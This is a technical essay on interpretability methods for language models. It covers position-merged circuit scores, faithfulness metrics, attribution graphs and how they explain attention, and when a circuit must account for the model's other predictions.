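Haklay and colleagues measured how much researchers lose by merging positions. They studied connections between attention heads and MLPs, not SAE features, as GPT-2 small performed the task of naming who received something. To measure how much positive and negative scores cancel, they ranked the connections once by the sum of signed scores across positions and once by the sum of absolute scores. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries. Changing the sample of prompts under the same ranking method changed only 3.9%.

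Merging positions can also make unimportant connections look important. A connection with an effect of 10 at each of twelve positions has a total effect of 120 and outranks one with an effect of 100 at a single position, even if that one effect is the crucial step. When Haklay and colleagues compared sums with each connection's largest effect at any position, the top 1% of connections differed by 17.5%, versus 3.6% when they changed the prompts. So merging positions leaves most of the ranking intact but changes it four or five times as much as sampling noise does.

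Their own method scores each connection separately at each position, including connections that run from one token to another. For these, it changes the key, query or value at one token and recomputes the attention head's output, so a feature of the text that matters because it redirects attention can get a high score. The search starts from the prediction at the final token. At each step it adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into a part already in the circuit, which may be at any later token. At the end it drops anything with no path back to the input.

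On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should choose a later year, these circuits matched the faithfulness of position-merged ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Circuits for the naming task, and for a gender-bias task on Llama-3-8B, were also much smaller at high faithfulness. Some of the reduction comes from counting a connection separately at each token. A position-merged circuit has to include a connection at every token to use it at one, so in a twelve-token prompt it may contain eleven useless copies. The smaller circuits are still better explanations because they specify where each step happens.

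Real prompts vary in length, so the researchers also group tokens into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and compare spans across prompts. Merging tokens within a span can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. When a language model defined the spans but had no information about which tokens mattered to GPT-2, it put all four digits of the start year in one span. Small circuits based on these spans were less faithful than circuits that separated the century from the last two digits, which GPT-2 has to compare. When given a list of influential tokens, the language model split the year correctly, and circuits based on its spans did about as well as those based on human-designed spans.

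### How much a faithful circuit leaves out

Elimadi's scores for SAE features also add effects across positions, so they include what features at the names contribute to the answer. In the version of GPT-2 small given only ordinary further training, 48 of the 1,612 active features accounted for half of the total absolute score, and 343 accounted for 90%. Any small circuit will therefore leave out most of the many features that each contribute a little.

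Elimadi ran a separate search over connections between attention heads and MLPs, with positions merged, rather than building circuits from these features. The same model needed 1,000 of its 32,491 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.87. With 8,000 it reached only 0.91, and with 16,000 it reached 0.98. A researcher who stopped at 85% would have left out the thousands of further connections needed to get close to full faithfulness. A version of the model trained to resist small disturbances of its inputs needed far fewer, reaching 0.97 with 2,000.

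Faithfulness for that second model then fell back to 0.92 when its circuit grew to 4,000 connections. Elimadi ranks connections by absolute score, so the circuits include some that work against the right answer. A faithfulness near 1 can therefore mean that a circuit includes nearly every connection that matters, or that the effects of the helpful and harmful connections it lacks happen to cancel out.

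Picking the top-scoring connections can also leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. When Elimadi required every new connection to join the existing circuit, faithfulness improved overall. We would expect this if some low-scoring connections matter because they link important steps.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues of Anthropic explain one prediction at a time. Their attribution graphs contain the transcoder features active on a prompt, the embeddings of its tokens, the transcoders' errors and the predicted next tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

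$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a is the activation of s and w sums every route from s to t through the residual stream and attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. The two features can be at different tokens. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so the researchers can trace where that input came from.

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it by influence on the prediction. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, rescale the weights into each feature so that they sum to 1, and multiply them along every path. If a feature at "Sally" supplies 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the answer, the path gives the first feature an influence of 0.2 even if it has no direct edge to the answer. By default, they keep the features and other nodes responsible for about 80% of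 the total influence. A feature that affects the answer only through another feature can therefore be kept, whatever its effect at its own token.

On 20 prompts, this measure predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than direct edges did, and direct edges did better than activation strength. This supports counting indirect paths. But Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in both their ablations and their graphs, so the check can't detect any influence a feature has by changing attention.

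The "completeness score" of their graphs is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and embeddings rather than from transcoder errors, which is different from what F(M∖C) measures. A stricter "replacement score" measures how much of the prediction they can trace all the way back to the input tokens. For a patent text that continues with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Pruning another graph, for an acronym, from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

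Freezing attention doesn't lower either score, because the scores compare only edges that are in the graph, and a feature that works only by directing attention has no edge for that influence. In principle, a graph could score 1 on both and still not explain why the model attended to the right token.

Ameisen and colleagues give several examples of this. Their graph for the second "Aunt" shows that information about "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it acts mainly through attention.

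A clear example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three "correct answer" features that fire on the right option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The graph left out their effect on the answer many tokens later, even though the search covered every token.

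### Explaining where attention goes

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Progress on Attention* by training SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and adding the resulting features to attribution graphs. The new features showed at which layer and token a piece of information arrived. They helped less than the researchers had hoped, because many resembled features already in the graph, and they didn't explain why a head attended where it did.

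Jermyn and colleagues trained "multi-token transcoders", whose features can move from one token to another using a learned mixture of attention heads. With only one head per feature, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that models often spread one attention behaviour over several heads. If so, ablating heads one at a time would understate what each behaviour contributes.

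Kamath and colleagues explain the attention score itself. If SAEs split the residual streams at the reading token q and an earlier token k into features, the score splits into pairs:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i(q)\, a_j(k)\; w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The a's are activations, the w's are decoder directions, and the matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. A large positive term means that feature i at the reading token and feature j at the earlier token together increase the head's attention to the earlier token. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which scores need explaining.

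On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, which shifted the model's answer as the mechanism predicts. They couldn't work out in detail how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

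The researchers also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They traced its "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties. When they replaced "yellow" with "red", the model answered "No", which they traced back to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features got their input from fairly similar features at "banana", so the edges alone didn't explain the different answers.

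One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" and carries the information when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23. In the banana example, the missing influence begins at the colour word, where the feature changes what information moves there from an earlier token, and it reaches the answer several tokens later.

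The method explains a head's scores one pair of tokens at a time, but the final attention weights depend on the scores of all the tokens. A token can receive more attention because something lowered the other tokens' scores, and the researchers have to look for such cases by hand. The method also uses SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so it approximates effects that pass through MLPs, and the approximation may hold only for the prompt being studied. These graphs are more complete than the earlier ones, but nobody has shown that they include everything that contributes to an answer.

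### Whether a circuit has to explain other predictions

One could object that explaining a single prediction doesn't require the total effect. A circuit for "Sally" is supposed to explain why the model predicts "Sally", so it doesn't matter whether the same features also help predict a comma twenty tokens later. Including every later prediction would fill the circuit with features for punctuation, grammar and topic, and make it harder to understand.

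The objection is right about circuits for one answer, which can be complete without information about other predictions if the search covers all earlier tokens and includes their influence on attention. If the answer is several tokens long, the metric should cover all of them, but it doesn't need to cover the rest of the text.

Whether it is safe to remove features depends on how people will use the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to recognise professions from biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier mostly learned gender. They found a circuit of 67 features for its decisions and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy in predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

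The circuit was enough for this purpose because the classifier makes only one decision per biography. If a researcher ablated the same 55 features in a model that writes biographies, pronouns and many other words in the output could change. The circuit contains no information about those effects, so the researcher would need to measure the loss at every later token before calling the ablation harmless.

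Claims about everything a feature does also require its total effect, which even a circuit for every prediction in a text might not capture. Marks and colleagues automatically found circuits for thousands of groups of similar next-token predictions, but adding more circuits might never cover the whole model. For example, suppose a topic feature lowers the loss by 0.002 nats at each of 500 later tokens. Its total effect is 1 nat, but with a threshold of 0.01 nats, it would be missing from all 500 circuits.

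The strongest claim is that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on text in general. Large total effects can suggest which features such a circuit should include, but they can't establish that it is complete, because features may back each other up or work only in combination. The researcher has to run the circuit and measure its average loss over all positions:

$$F_{\text{text}}(C) = \frac{L(\varnothing) - L(C)}{L(\varnothing) - L(M)}$$

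A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still predict much worse than the full model. If the full model has a loss of 3.30 and the empty circuit 8.00, a circuit with a loss of 3.77 is 90% faithful, yet its loss is 0.47 nats per token higher than the full model's on average. Reporting the loss alongside the ratio is therefore worthwhile, as is running the same test on the rest of the model to look for backup components.
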